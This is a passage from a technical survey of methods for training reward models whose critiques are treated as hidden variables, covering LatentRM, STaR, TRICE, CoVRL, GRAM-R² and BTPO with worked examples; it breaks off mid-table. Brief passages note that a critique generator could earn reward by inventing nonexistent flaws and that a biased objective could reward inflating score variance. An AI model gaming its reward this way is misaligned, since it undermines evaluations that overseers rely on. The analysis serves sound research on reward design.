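A language model's state at any point depends only on the text before it, so s_i can't copy the written score for output i. It can still depend on the scores written for earlier outputs.

Each training step uses 128 comparisons and goes as follows:

1. The generator writes eight critiques of each comparison.
2. For each critique z_j, the scorer computes the probability of the recorded preference. Its logarithm, R_j = log P(y|x,z_j), is the critique's reward.
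3. Subtracting the average reward of the eight critiques gives each one's advantage, A_j.
4. The scorer's weights change to make the recorded preference more probable. The generator's weights change to make critiques with positive advantages more probable and the others less so.

The generator needs a policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning, because one can't differentiate through the sampling of words. With the scorer held fixed, the gradient of the bound is

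∇ Σ_z P(z|x) · R(z) = Σ_z P(z|x) · R(z) · ∇ log P(z|x)

The right-hand side is an average over the generator's own critiques, so we can estimate it from eight samples. Subtracting the mean reduces the noise.

In the oxygen example with likelihoods of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.10, suppose that four of the eight critiques mention the capitals, two mention respiration and two praise the science. Their rewards are −0.105, −0.511 and −2.303, with a mean of −0.756. The advantages are therefore +0.651 for capitals, +0.245 for respiration and −1.547 for science, so the update mostly discourages the science critique. (The mean includes each critique's own reward, which shrinks the expected update by one eighth but doesn't change its direction.)

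The negative advantages probably matter. Mahan and colleagues had a model write critiques without the label, then fine-tuned it only on the critiques that reached the right verdict. It scored 67.4% on familiar data, about the same as before training. A version that also learned from the wrong critiques, as examples to avoid, scored 73.9%.

A critique that breaks the required format gets an advantage one point below that of the worst valid critique, however well it might have predicted the preference. This rule is part of the loop but doesn't come from the bound.

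The reward could use the plain probability P(y|x,z) instead of its logarithm. The average of P(y|x,z) over the generator's critiques is exactly P(y|x), so this would leave no gap for a single comparison. But it would give almost no signal when every critique makes the recorded preference very improbable. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared such rewards on mathematics and on long free-form answers. Only log-probability rewards worked well in every setting. Plain probabilities failed on long answers because the chance of an exact match was tiny.

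They also found that, as a side effect, log-probability rewards made the reasoning shorter at first, and that it stayed very short when the answers were long. LatentRM's format rules should prevent the critique from disappearing entirely, but they don't guarantee that it contains anything useful.

### Rankings of more than two outputs

LatentRM's training data include lists of up to eight outputs, so y can be a whole ranking. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry rule to this case. As *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) explains it, a person picks the best item, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If y_1 is the top output and y_k the last, the probability of the ranking is

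P(y | x, z) = Π_i exp(s_{y_i}) / Σ_{j ≥ i} exp(s_{y_j})

Suppose three outputs have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The first wins the opening round with probability e² / (e² + e + 1) = 0.665, and the second then beats the third with probability e / (e + 1) = 0.731. This ranking therefore has probability 0.665 · 0.731 = 0.486. With only two outputs, there is one round and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry rule.

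If the annotators rated two outputs as equal, Lee and colleagues add the probabilities of every strict order that fits the ratings. In the example, a tie for second place allows both orders of the last two outputs, so the probability is 0.665.

The logarithm matters more for longer lists. Eight outputs have 40,320 possible orders, so an untrained scorer gives the correct order a probability of about 0.00002.

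### What the shortcut costs

Setting q to the prior makes the gap equal to KL( P(z|x) ‖ P(z|x,y) ), the divergence from the prior to the true posterior, which was 0.335 in the oxygen example. Tang and colleagues reduce the gap by averaging the probabilities from several samples before taking the logarithm, which did better on mathematics than using a single sample.

The objective also doesn't reward varied critiques. In the full ELBO, the entropy of q rewards variety, but here it cancels against the expected log-prior. This leaves a weighted average of the rewards, which is highest when all the weight is on the critique with the highest reward. In the oxygen example, the generator would learn to mention only the capitals, even though the respiration error is real and might have been the annotator's reason.

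The exact log-probability has the same optimum for a single comparison, but is much more tolerant of variety before training gets there. Take the two cat pictures again, where 70% of annotators choose A and 30% choose B. The table compares two invented generators on the average over annotators:

| What the generator writes | Exact log-probability | Bound with q = prior |
|---|---|---|
| A case for A 70% of the time and for B 30%, each making its favorite 95% probable | −0.612 | −1.288 |
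| Always a balanced critique that makes A 70% probable | −0.611 | −0.611 |

The exact log-probability hardly distinguishes between a generator that argues for one side at a time and one that writes a balanced critique, but the bound strongly favors the balanced critique. PARROT's fine-tuning leads to the one-sided generator, because its teacher argues for one side at a time. Favoring safe critiques is therefore not always a drawback, since the safe critique of a pair that divides people is the one that mentions both flaws.

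### Results on a 4-billion-parameter model

Lee and colleagues trained LatentRM for one pass over 43,201 examples covering general requests, mathematics, science and code, safety, and adversarial pairs. They compared it with a scalar model, a generative model and another two-part model, all built on the same base model. The latter shares LatentRM's design, but its generator is rewarded when the scores it writes rank the outputs correctly, whether or not its critique helps the scorer.

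Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. RM-Bench tests whether a model can detect subtle differences in content despite misleading style, and PPE Correctness contains prompts that require careful reasoning. The last column gives LatentRM's length-corrected win rate, in per cent. Each reward model was used to train a chatbot, and another language model compared the chatbots' answers.

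| Reward model | Kendall's tau, held-out data | RM-Bench (%) | PPE Correctness (%) | LatentRM's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7 | 65.8 | 58.5 |
| Generative, before training | 0.497 | 77.8 | 67.2 | – |
| Generative, trained | 0.588 | 81.3 | 64.0 | 51.5 |
| Two-part, separate objectives | 0.706 | 81.7 | 71.9 | 52.0 |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8 | 72.1 | – |

LatentRM scores highest in every column, but the table supports the two-part design much more strongly than the latent-variable objective. On RM-Bench, LatentRM beats the scalar model by 7.1 points, and the version with separate objectives beats it by 6.0. On PPE Correctness, the leads are 6.3 and 6.1. The remaining differences are small, and Lee and colleagues ran every experiment with a single random seed, so a second run might reverse some of them. The two versions may also differ in more than their objectives,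 because the paper lists a penalty for drifting from the starting model only for the baselines.

The win rates are consistent with this. They were measured after 100 steps of reinforcement learning, using 200 prompts from each of five datasets, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. LatentRM's chatbot clearly won against the scalar model (58.5%) and against the chatbot before training (56.9%). The other two rates are close enough to 50% that they could be due to chance. LatentRM's chatbot gave the shortest answers of the four trained chatbots, 1,289 tokens on average, so it didn't win by being wordy.

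The average log-probability of the held-out rankings is −1.031 for LatentRM and −1.175 for the scalar model. The scalar model has no hidden variable, so its figure is exact. LatentRM's figure is an estimate of a lower bound, and its true log-probability is at least as high as that bound, so the comparison is safe evidence that LatentRM gives the rankings higher probability. The comparison with separate objectives (−1.053) is less secure because both figures are bounds, and the model with the higher bound may not have the higher true log-probability.

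However, the held-out data may favor models that reason. Lee and colleagues applied their filter against surface cues before they split the data, so the test set lacks many of the pairs on which a scalar model would do well. The scalar model beats LatentRM on the easy part of RM-Bench (86.7% to 83.5%) and on the instruction-following part of PPE Correctness (64.1% to 55.4%), but it loses on the hard part of RM-Bench (61.6% to 81.3%).

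Safety is LatentRM's weakest area in the held-out data. Its tau there is 0.850, compared with 0.875 with separate objectives and 0.929 for the scalar model. The chatbot trained with LatentRM also did worse on safety and adversarial prompts than the one trained with separate objectives. Lee and colleagues suspect that LatentRM concentrated on general requests and mathematics, which make up 70% of the training data. But the scalar model was trained on the same mixture and scored highest on safety, so the mixture can't be the whole explanation. LatentRM scores 95.1% on the safety part of RM-Bench, slightly above the other two models, so the weakness may be specific to one dataset.

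### Weighing it against preference anchoring

Hiding the label makes good critiques harder to find. Lin and colleagues prove this for the exact posterior. If μ is the average of P(y|x,z) over the prior, its average over the true posterior is

μ + Var( P(y|x,z) ) / μ

where the variance is taken over the prior. In the oxygen example the average rises from 0.60 to 0.60 + 0.12/0.60 = 0.80. The advantage could be much larger on hard pairs. If the generator detects the decisive flaw once in 50 attempts, eight critiques have only a 15% chance of including it.

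Lin and colleagues also tested the idea on 50 hard questions that a small model had failed in all eight attempts. When they gave the model the answer, it produced sound reasoning for more than half of the questions, according to a GPT-5 judge. Preferences differ because a critique of two outputs has a fair chance of favoring the right one by luck, so the generator will usually get some reward on a hard pair, but often for a guess.

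Wen and colleagues' experiments on reasoning questions suggest that sampling some explanations with the answer and some without it works better than sampling them all one way. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with several methods and averaged each method's scores on nine benchmarks. Tang and colleagues' method, which samples without the answer, averaged 46.5%. Lin and colleagues' method, which samples with it, averaged 47.8%, and Wen and colleagues' method, using an equal mixture of both kinds of sample, averaged 50.2%. When they varied the mixture, sampling mostly with the answer worked better than sampling mostly without it. Nobody has reported the equivalent comparison for preferences.

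LatentRM's clearest advantage is that its scorer trains on the same kind of critique it receives in use. Suppose that critiques written without the label favor the right output 70% of the time, and that the scorer relies on them entirely. Training on such critiques teaches it to give the favored output a probability of 70%, so the right output's average log-probability is −0.61. If it trained on anchored critiques instead, which nearly always agree with the label, it might learn to give the favored output 99%. The average would then fall to −1.39 in use, when the label is hidden. PARROT has less of this problem than the example suggests, because its student learns to write critiques as well as to read them, but its training text still contains almost no critiques that reach the wrong verdict.

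There is some direct evidence that hints distort critiques. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward model the correct verdict when the model couldn't reach it unaided. They observed that the hint sometimes led the model to "shortcut the generated critique", especially on reasoning tasks, but they don't say how often.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a weaker kind of hint. Five small language models compared two summaries, usually paraphrases by the same model, each labelled with the kind of system that had supposedly written it. When the researchers corrected labels they had swapped, judges that gave a verdict directly changed it 76–85% of the time. Judges that had to write down their evidence before scoring changed it only 5–22% of the time, partly because they called most pairs a tie.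 These labels named a source rather than a winner, so the experiment supports Lee and colleagues' worry only indirectly. Lee and colleagues didn't train a version of LatentRM with label-conditioned critiques, which would have tested the worry.

When the label is hidden, a critique drawn from the prior carries no information about the recorded choice once x is fixed, so the generator can't tailor an invented flaw to the annotator's verdict. It can still invent flaws, because its reward doesn't depend on whether they are real. *R-Align* (2026) criticises reward models trained only on outcomes because nothing checks whether their reasoning is valid, and LatentRM's reward is also based on an outcome. If annotators usually prefer the longer answer, a critique that attributes a nonexistent error to the shorter one will earn a good reward on most pairs.

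## How can the posterior over explanations be approximated more closely?

PARROT's prompted teacher never adapts to the student's posterior, and LatentRM's generator never receives the label. Several methods between these extremes use the recorded answer to move q towards the true posterior, and most of them let q change as the model learns. Nearly all were developed for questions with checkable answers, where x is the question, z the model's reasoning and y the answer. Researchers have tried only two of them on preferences, the training loop STaR and a rule for choosing among candidate explanations.

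### Keeping the rationales that work

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses the loop that the first section outlined. When the model fails to reach the right answer, it tries again with that answer as a hint. *STaR* keeps the rationales that reach the right answer, with or without a hint, and leaves the hints out of the training text. Each round fine-tunes the original model on the kept rationales, and the fine-tuned model writes the rationales for the next round.

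For questions with checkable answers, such a filter comes close to exact posterior sampling. But STaR generates one rationale per question, choosing the most probable token at each step, so its q puts all its probability on one rationale. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more randomly made the model worse, because it reached more correct answers through bad reasoning.

With a 6-billion-parameter model, STaR answered 72.5% of questions correctly on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. Fine-tuning on the answers alone gave 60.0%, and STaR without the hints gave 68.8%. On grade-school mathematics, STaR scored only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for fine-tuning on answers, and the hints added 0.6 points.

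STaR is also biased towards easy questions, like the other filters described in an earlier section. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, point out that STaR's update is approximately the maximum-likelihood update multiplied by P(y|x). A question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time therefore gets eighteen times the weight of one it answers correctly 5% of the time.

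A more serious problem for preferences is that a two-way choice is easy to guess. Zelikman and colleagues warn that binary decisions yield many poor rationales, and call filtering them out an open problem. Suppose that 40% of rationales are sound and always lead to the right answer, while the other 60% are worthless and lead to a random answer. With five possible answers, 77% of the rationales that pass the filter are sound, but with two, only 57% are. An exact posterior sampler would do no better, because a worthless rationale still gives the recorded label a probability of one half.

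Mahan and colleagues used STaR to train preference judges, and the version that also learned from failed critiques worked better. Its gain was larger on pairs of answers to mathematics, code and logic problems, where it scored 90.2%, compared with 68.8% for the untrained judge.

Mahan and colleagues also tested a version in which the model that wrote the rationales received the label for every pair. It matched the version that learned from failures on familiar data, but scored below even the untrained judge on the benchmark RewardBench. They suspect that the hinted rationales were too unlike the judge's own writing. A related experiment partly supports this. When GPT-4 wrote all the training rationales, the judge scored 62.6% on familiar data. When GPT-4 wrote only the first round and the judge wrote the next two itself, its accuracy rose from 62.9% to 68.6% and then 71.7%. But training a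 judge on its own rationales doesn't always improve it. When the first round came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model instead, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 77.1% to 63.4% over three rounds.

### A memory of past rationales

Phan and colleagues replace STaR's filter with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a difficult distribution through a sequence of random changes. Their algorithm, TRICE, stores one rationale z for each question. The first one comes from a prompt that may include the answer. Whenever the question comes up in training, the current model writes a new rationale z′ without the answer, and z′ replaces z with probability

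min( 1, P(y|x,z′) / P(y|x,z) )

The uncomputable sum P(y|x) cancels out of this ratio. For questions with checkable answers, the rule is to accept z′ if it reaches the right answer and otherwise keep the old rationale. The model then trains on the rationales in memory.

The general rule would suit preferences, where the likelihoods are graded. In the oxygen example with likelihoods of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.10, suppose that the memory holds the capitals rationale. The model proposes the science rationale 30% of the time, and TRICE accepts it with probability 0.10/0.90 = 0.11. In the other direction, the model proposes capitals 50% of the time and TRICE always accepts. If the memory holds capitals 75% of the time and science 5% of the time, the two flows are equal:

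0.75 · 0.30 · 0.11 = 0.05 · 0.50 · 1 = 0.025

The same holds for the other pairs, so with a fixed model the memory converges to the true posterior. During training the model keeps changing, so the memory lags behind it. The lag would probably be short for preferences, because TRICE accepts 70% of proposals in this example.

TRICE can also learn from wrong rationales. It subtracts β · ∇ log P(z′|x) from the update, where β is the share of the other new rationales in the batch that succeed. This term averages to zero, so it adds no bias. If z′ succeeds, the update is multiplied by 1 − β, and if z′ fails, the model learns to avoid it. The noise in the update therefore disappears as accuracy approaches 100%.

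Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks, and on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. They kept the language model fixed and trained only a short sequence of vectors placed before the prompt. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Rejection sampling, four new rationales each time | 64.6 | 77.9 |
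| TRICE without the subtracted term | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 |

TRICE beats STaR easily on both. By the end of training, it had found a successful rationale for 98.8% of the GSM8K training questions, compared with 80.2% for STaR. Its final accuracy on GSM8K was lower than that of rejection sampling, although Phan and colleagues conclude that TRICE outperforms it. Even a version that started from human-written examples reached only 77.7%. TRICE's advantage on GSM8K was that it reached high training accuracy much sooner. Phan and colleagues did not test it on preferences.

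### Averaging several draws

A simpler way to close the gap is to leave q as the prior and average several draws, as Tang and colleagues do. With n rationales, the bound is

ELBO_n = E[ log( (1/n) · Σ_i P(y|x,z_i) ) ]

In the oxygen example, the bound rises from −0.846 with one draw to −0.645 with two and −0.563 with four, compared with a true value of −0.511. Most of the improvement comes from mixed draws. A pair with one capitals rationale and one science rationale comes up 30% of the time, and it contributes −0.693 instead of −1.204.

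The update has one part for the rationales and one for the predictions made from them:

Σ_i A_i · ∇ log P(z_i|x) + Σ_i w_i · ∇ log P(y|x,z_i)

w_i = P(y|x,z_i) / Σ_j P(y|x,z_j)

The advantage A_i is the logarithm of the average likelihood with rationale i included, minus the logarithm of the average without it. For the mixed pair, the capitals rationale has a weight of 0.9 and an advantage of log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61, while the science rationale has a weight of 0.1 and an advantage of log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59.

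The weights act as a rough posterior. Drawing two rationales from the prior and picking one by weight gives capitals, respiration and science with probabilities of 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. The prior probabilities are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, and the true posterior probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05.

Tang and colleagues compared one, two, four and eight samples on mathematics problems. With more samples, the model reached higher accuracy for the same amount of drift from its starting point. But each rationale's advantage depends on all the others, so the first part of the update becomes noisier as the number of samples grows. They rescaled and clipped the advantages to control this noise. With a 70-billion-parameter model, their method reached about 70% on the test set, slightly better than reinforcement learning that checks the answers.

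For preferences, averaging would also reduce the single-draw bound's penalty on one-sided critiques. For the one-sided generator in the previous section's cat example, the bound rises from −1.288 with one draw to −0.939 with two and −0.671 with eight, while the balanced generator's bound stays at −0.611. LatentRM already samples eight critiques per comparison, so it could use the averaged bound with almost no extra computation.

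Drawing more samples from q can't make up for rationales that q never produces. If q never produces the science rationale, the bound can't exceed log 0.57 = −0.562, however many samples one draws.

### Training a sampler to match the posterior

One can also train q itself. Before settling on TRICE, Phan and colleagues tried an older method called reweighted wake-sleep. It samples several rationales from a q that receives the answer, weights each by P(y,z|x)/q(z|x,y), and trains both the model and q on the weighted samples.

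This failed in two ways. In some runs, the rationales shrank until they were empty. A rationale's weight is the product of one ratio per token, and the typical ratio is slightly below 1 where q and the prior differ, so the weighting favors short rationales. At 0.98 per token, a 50-token rationale has a weight of 0.36 and a 200-token rationale has a weight of 0.02.

Careful tuning sometimes prevented the collapse, but then q learned to write the same reasoning as the prior and add the right answer at the end. In one run, the KL divergence between q and the prior was 0.61 nats over the whole reasoning and 42.5 nats over the final answer. With preferences, the equivalent would be a critique that gives reasons to prefer B and then concludes that A is better, and a consistency filter might well pass it.

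*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses a different objective, taken from generative flow networks. The model learns to produce each text with a probability proportional to its reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the text with the highest reward. If the reward is R(z) = P(y,z|x), the resulting distribution is the true posterior. In the oxygen example the rewards are 0.45, 0.12 and 0.03, so the model should write the three rationales 75%, 20% and 5% of the time.

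The loss compares pairs of stopping points in the same text. Let Q(i) be the probability that the sampler writes the first i tokens and then stops, and let R(i) be the reward for stopping there. For every i < j, the loss includes

( log( Q(j)/Q(i) ) − log( R(j)/R(i) ) )²

Because only ratios appear, the uncomputable sum cancels again.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference by asking a language model for random integers between 0 and 100. Reward-maximising training taught it to give valid numbers, but it gave some far more often than others. With their method, the KL divergence from a uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001. In more practical tests, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 10.9 percentage points at classifying sentences as subjective or objective, using only ten labelled examples. On integer arithmetic with 50 demonstrations, it beat both fine-tuning and standard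 reinforcement learning by 63%.

They did not try it on preferences, where one of their shortcuts, leaving the answer out of the sampler's input, would fail. This shortcut works if each question has a single right answer. But when 70% of annotators choose A and 30% choose B, the same rationale has a different reward for each label, so the sampler needs the label as an input.

Zhou and colleagues also train a q that receives the answer. Each round begins with the update that the section on the bound described, in which q learns to imitate M rationales that the model wrote without the answer. Each rationale has the weight

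w_m = P(y|x,z_m) / Σ_j P(y|x,z_j)

Eight draws from the oxygen prior might contain four capitals, two respiration and two science rationales. The total weights of these groups would be 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04, close to the posterior. Because q imitates whole rationales, it has less opportunity to learn the pasting trick. But it learns nothing from a question if none of the M rationales succeeds.

In the second half of the round, q writes K rationales and the model trains on them with weights proportional to

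( P(z|x) / q(z|x,y) )^(1/length) · P(y|x,z)

The exact weight has no exponent. Zhou and colleagues add the exponent because the ratio varies enormously over thousands of tokens, and they acknowledge that it introduces some bias. The bias can be large. For example, if two 200-token rationales have log-ratios of −20 and −25, the exact ratio favours the first by 148 to 1, but the adjusted ratio favours it by only 1.03 to 1. The weights then come almost entirely from P(y|x,z), and the label counts twice because q already depends on it. If q were the true posterior in the oxygen example, this would raise the probability of capitals from 0.75 to 0.84 and lower that of science from 0.05 to under 0.01.

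Zhou and colleagues report consistent improvements over strong baselines on mathematics, code and science questions, with two families of models. They report no results on preferences, where P(y|x,z) would be easier to compute. They estimate it by sampling answers and checking them, because a mathematical answer can have many correct forms. A preference label has only one form, so the model can compute its probability exactly.

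### Training the prior and posterior together

Wen and colleagues train on the token-by-token mixture of prior and posterior that came up in the section on the bound. Their method is called CoVRL, for coupled variational reinforcement learning. Sampling from the mixture directly would mean running both distributions for every new token. Instead, CoVRL chooses one of them at random for each rationale and corrects for the choice with a ratio for every token:

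r = ( ½ · P(token) + ½ · q(token) ) / (probability under the distribution that wrote it)

The reward for a rationale is log P(y|x,z) minus the batch average. A separate KL term keeps the mixture close to the prior. Since one language model supplies both distributions, the correction needs only two extra passes over each finished rationale.

If each oxygen rationale were a single token, a capitals rationale sampled from q would have a ratio of 0.625/0.75 = 0.83, and a science rationale would have a ratio of 0.175/0.05 = 3.5. The science rationale, which q rarely samples, would therefore get a large weight. CoVRL limits such weights by clipping.

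On mathematics and general reasoning questions, CoVRL improved on the untrained model by 12.4% and on the strongest comparable method by 2.3%. Wen and colleagues give two reasons for showing the model the answer during training. It helps on hard questions, and it keeps sound reasoning from earning a low reward just because the model would have worded the answer differently. Only the first reason applies to preferences, since the label is always A or B.

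### Choosing among candidate explanations

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, choose among four candidate rationales for each preference label. Their rule, described earlier, favours text that is probable given the comparison and label but improbable on its own. It comes from maximising

log π(z|x,y) − log π(z)

where π is the explainer.

Wang, Mu and colleagues present this as choosing the most probable rationale under Bayes' rule. In fact it removes the part of Bayes' rule that favours rationales with high prior probability. The rule states that

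log P(z|x,y) = log P(x,y|z) + log P(z) − log P(x,y)

Subtracting log P(z) from both sides of Bayes' rule in log form leaves log P(x,y|z) − log P(x,y) on the right. Since log P(x,y) is the same for every candidate, the highest-scoring rationale is the one that makes the comparison and its label most probable, however low its own prior probability. The derivation in the paper's appendix starts from likelihood times prior, but then subtracts the log-prior where Bayes' rule adds it.

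The two criteria can disagree sharply. Suppose that, for this comparison, the stock phrase "the first answer is more helpful" has a prior probability of 0.40 and a likelihood of 0.85, while a precise remark about capital letters has a prior of 0.01 and a likelihood of 0.95. Under the true posterior, the stock phrase is about 36 times as probable as the remark, but a rule that ignores the prior selects the remark. The remark may well be the better choice for training text, but selecting it makes q a worse approximation to the posterior.

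The rule also rewards something besides explaining the label. The difference splits into two parts:

log P(z|x,y) − log P(z) = [ log P(y|x,z) − log P(y|x) ] + [ log P(z|x) − log P(z) ]

The first bracket measures how well the rationale predicts the label, and it can't exceed −log P(y|x), which is 0.51 in the oxygen example. The second measures how specific the text is to this comparison, and it has no such limit. The rationale in the earlier example had a log-probability of −50 in context and −200 on its own, so nearly all of the difference of 150 comes from the second bracket. A detailed description of both answers could therefore score very well even if it gave no reason for the choice. Subtracting log π(z|x) instead would isolate the first bracket.

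In practice, Wang, Mu and colleagues use the ratio given earlier, which doesn't always rank rationales in the same order as the difference. A second rationale with log-probabilities of −120 and −300 has a larger difference than the first (180 against 150) but a lower score (−0.40 against −0.25).

The full method's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, while a generative model trained on the same million labels without rationales scored 79.2%. The full method also used 1.5 million unlabelled comparisons and human-written feedback, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of the selection rule alone.

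### Cost, bias and variance

| Method | Tests so far | Extra cost | Main bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Reasoning questions and preferences | One or two rationales per question in each round | Favours easy questions, with one rationale for each | Low |
| TRICE | Reasoning questions | One new rationale per visit, and a memory | The memory lags behind the model | Falls as accuracy rises |
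| Several draws from the prior | Mathematics | n rationales per question | Shrinks as n grows | Grows with n |
| Generative flow network | Classification, arithmetic and filling in text | A trained sampler, with a reward for every stopping point | Depends on how well the sampler fits | Low once trained |
| Zhou and colleagues' trained q | Reasoning questions | A second trained model | Weights that barely correct for q | Reduced by those weights |
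| CoVRL | Reasoning questions | Two passes over each rationale | Clipped ratios | Moderate, from rare samples |
| GRAM-R² selection | Preferences | Four candidates for each pair | Ignores the prior and rewards topical detail | Low |

Much of the trade-off comes from the ratio P(z|x)/q(z|x,y), which any method that samples from a label-conditioned q needs to weight its samples correctly. Over hundreds of tokens, this ratio becomes extremely noisy. Zhou and colleagues shrink the ratio, which reduces the noise but introduces bias. TRICE and the averaging method don't need the ratio because they sample from the prior.

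Sampling from the prior looks like the better choice for preferences, because the model often guesses the label correctly by luck and so seldom lacks usable samples. A label-conditioned q helps most when the prior rarely produces the decisive rationale, but on preferences the exact posterior rarely produces it either. Suppose the model mentions the decisive flaw in 2% of its critiques, and the recorded label is 95% probable after those critiques and 50% probable after all others. The true posterior then mentions the flaw only 3.7% of the time. Exact expectation-maximisation would need seven rounds to raise that above half, even if the model could fit this one comparison freely.

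## When does the bound fail for Bradley–Terry preferences?

The bounds in the earlier sections all assume that the probability of the recorded preference is an average of P(y|x,z) over rationales. Feng and colleagues build a reward model that doesn't have this form. It writes a separate rationale for each output without access to the other output, and they argue that the resulting likelihood "cannot be optimized using Jensen-style bounds". They instead estimate its gradient directly, using Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO), described here from the March 2026 version of their paper. The usual bound does fail for their model, but a fairly small change to the model restores it.

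### Two rationales and two averages

BTPO's model scores each output in a conversation with two prompts. The first prompt contains the request, one output, and an instruction to evaluate that output carefully. After the model writes its evaluation, the second prompt requests a yes-or-no verdict, for instance on whether the response is helpful and harmless. The output's score is the probability the model assigns to the word "Yes", and the model doesn't generate an answer.

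In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to make a cappuccino. The preferred output gives rough instructions, and the other offers to look up a recipe on a website. According to the model's evaluations of each output, the instructions are somewhat helpful but lack detail, and the website doesn't seem to exist. Neither evaluation compares the two outputs.

Let A be the preferred output, z_A a rationale about it, and s_A(z_A) the probability of "Yes" after that rationale. Define the same quantities for B. Since different rationales lead to different scores, each output's overall score is an average over the rationales that the model might write:

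S_A = E[ s_A(z_A) ] and S_B = E[ s_B(z_B) ]

Feng and colleagues put these averages into the Bradley–Terry rule in place of exp r(A) and exp r(B):

P(A ≻ B | x) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

This is a ratio of two averages. A procedure with restarts gives the same ratio. It picks one of the two outputs at random, writes a rationale about it, and draws a verdict. If the verdict is "Yes", that output wins, and otherwise the procedure starts again. In each round A wins with probability S_A/2 and B with probability S_B/2, so A wins overall with probability S_A / (S_A + S_B).

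### Why Jensen's inequality no longer gives a bound

The logarithm of the ratio has two parts:

log P(A ≻ B | x) = log S_A − log(S_A + S_B)

Jensen's inequality bounds the first part from below, as before:

log S_A ≥ E[ log s_A(z_A) ]

It also gives a lower bound on the other logarithm, but the minus sign turns this into an upper bound:

−log(S_A + S_B) ≤ −E[ log( s_A(z_A) + s_B(z_B) ) ]

Replacing both parts therefore lowers one and raises the other. The result is the average logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability, which can be above or below the true value.

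Suppose that A always scores 0.4, while B scores 0.9 after half of its rationales and 0.1 after the other half. B's average is 0.5, so the true log-likelihood is log(0.4/0.9) = −0.811. The average of the logs is

½ · log(0.4/1.3) + ½ · log(0.4/0.5) = ½ · (−1.179) + ½ · (−0.223) = −0.701

The average of the logs is above the true value here, so it isn't a lower bound. If the annotator had preferred B instead, the true value would be −0.588 and the average of the logs would be −0.989, which is below it. The average tends to exceed the true value when the rejected output's scores vary more than the preferred output's.

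Training on this average could therefore reward the model for making a rejected output's score vary more across rationales, even if the likelihood doesn't improve. If B scored 0.5 after every rationale, the average of the logs would equal the true log-likelihood, −0.811. If B scored 1 after half of its rationales and 0 after the rest, the average would rise to −0.626, but the log-likelihood would still be −0.811.

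Averaging several draws before taking the logarithm, which tightened the bound in the previous section, reduces this error but doesn't change its sign. In the example, the expected value is −0.756 with two rationales per output and −0.785 with four, and it approaches −0.811 from above as the number of rationales grows.

### Other ways to bound the ratio

Jebara and Pentland's *On Reversing Jensen's Inequality* described this problem in classifiers with hidden variables before it arose in language models. These classifiers are trained to maximise the probability of a label given the data, which is also a ratio: the joint probability of the data and that label, divided by the total over all labels. Jensen's inequality bounds the numerator from below, but a lower bound on the ratio also requires an upper bound on the denominator.

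They derived one for mixtures of exponential-family distributions, a class that includes Gaussians and multinomials. On a synthetic two-class problem, training with both kinds of bound reached 93% accuracy, compared with 59% for ordinary maximum likelihood, but each pass took roughly twice as long. The derivation relies on a convexity property that these distributions have in their parameters, so it doesn't carry over to the weights of a language model.

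*SPG* (2025) addresses a similar problem in diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked words and whose exact log-probabilities are impractical to compute. Reinforcement learning has to make good samples more probable and bad ones less probable, but reducing a lower bound on a bad sample's log-probability doesn't guarantee that the log-probability itself falls. *SPG* therefore maximises a lower bound for good samples and minimises an upper bound for bad ones, which together give a lower bound on the whole objective.

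For Feng and colleagues' ratio, there is also an elementary upper bound that needs no assumption about the language model. A straight line that touches the logarithm's curve lies above it everywhere else, so for any positive constant c,

log(S_A + S_B) ≤ (S_A + S_B)/c − 1 + log c

The averages S_A and S_B now appear outside the logarithm, so samples estimate them without bias. Combined with Jensen's inequality for log S_A, this gives a valid bound:

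log P(A ≻ B | x) ≥ E[ log s_A(z_A) ] − (S_A + S_B)/c + 1 − log c

In the example, c = 1 gives −0.916 − 0.9 + 1 = −0.816, just below the true −0.811. The bound gets looser as c moves away from S_A + S_B (c = 2 gives −1.059), so training would have to fit a suitable c to each comparison. Feng and colleagues don't try this, but the example shows that their likelihood can still be bounded from below even though the standard bound fails.

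### Where the average goes

Lee and colleagues avoid the problem because each critique in LatentRM covers all the outputs together, and the model averages the resulting Bradley–Terry probabilities over critiques. This puts the average outside the ratio, leaving only one logarithm to bound with Jensen's inequality.

A model can also keep separate hidden variables for the two outputs and still have a bound. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, do this with numerical vectors in place of text. Their objective averages the log Bradley–Terry probability over the vectors for both outputs, then subtracts a KL term for each. With text, the corresponding model is

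P(A ≻ B | x) = E[ s_A(z_A) / ( s_A(z_A) + s_B(z_B) ) ]

In the counterexample this probability is ½ · 0.308 + ½ · 0.8 = 0.554, and its logarithm is −0.591. The average of the logs, −0.701, is a valid lower bound on this logarithm, though it is not a valid bound for the other model.

The disagreement between these papers is therefore about what the model is, and it can change which output wins. Suppose now that A scores 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance and B always scores 0.4:

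| | Calculation | P(A ≻ B) |
|---|---|---|
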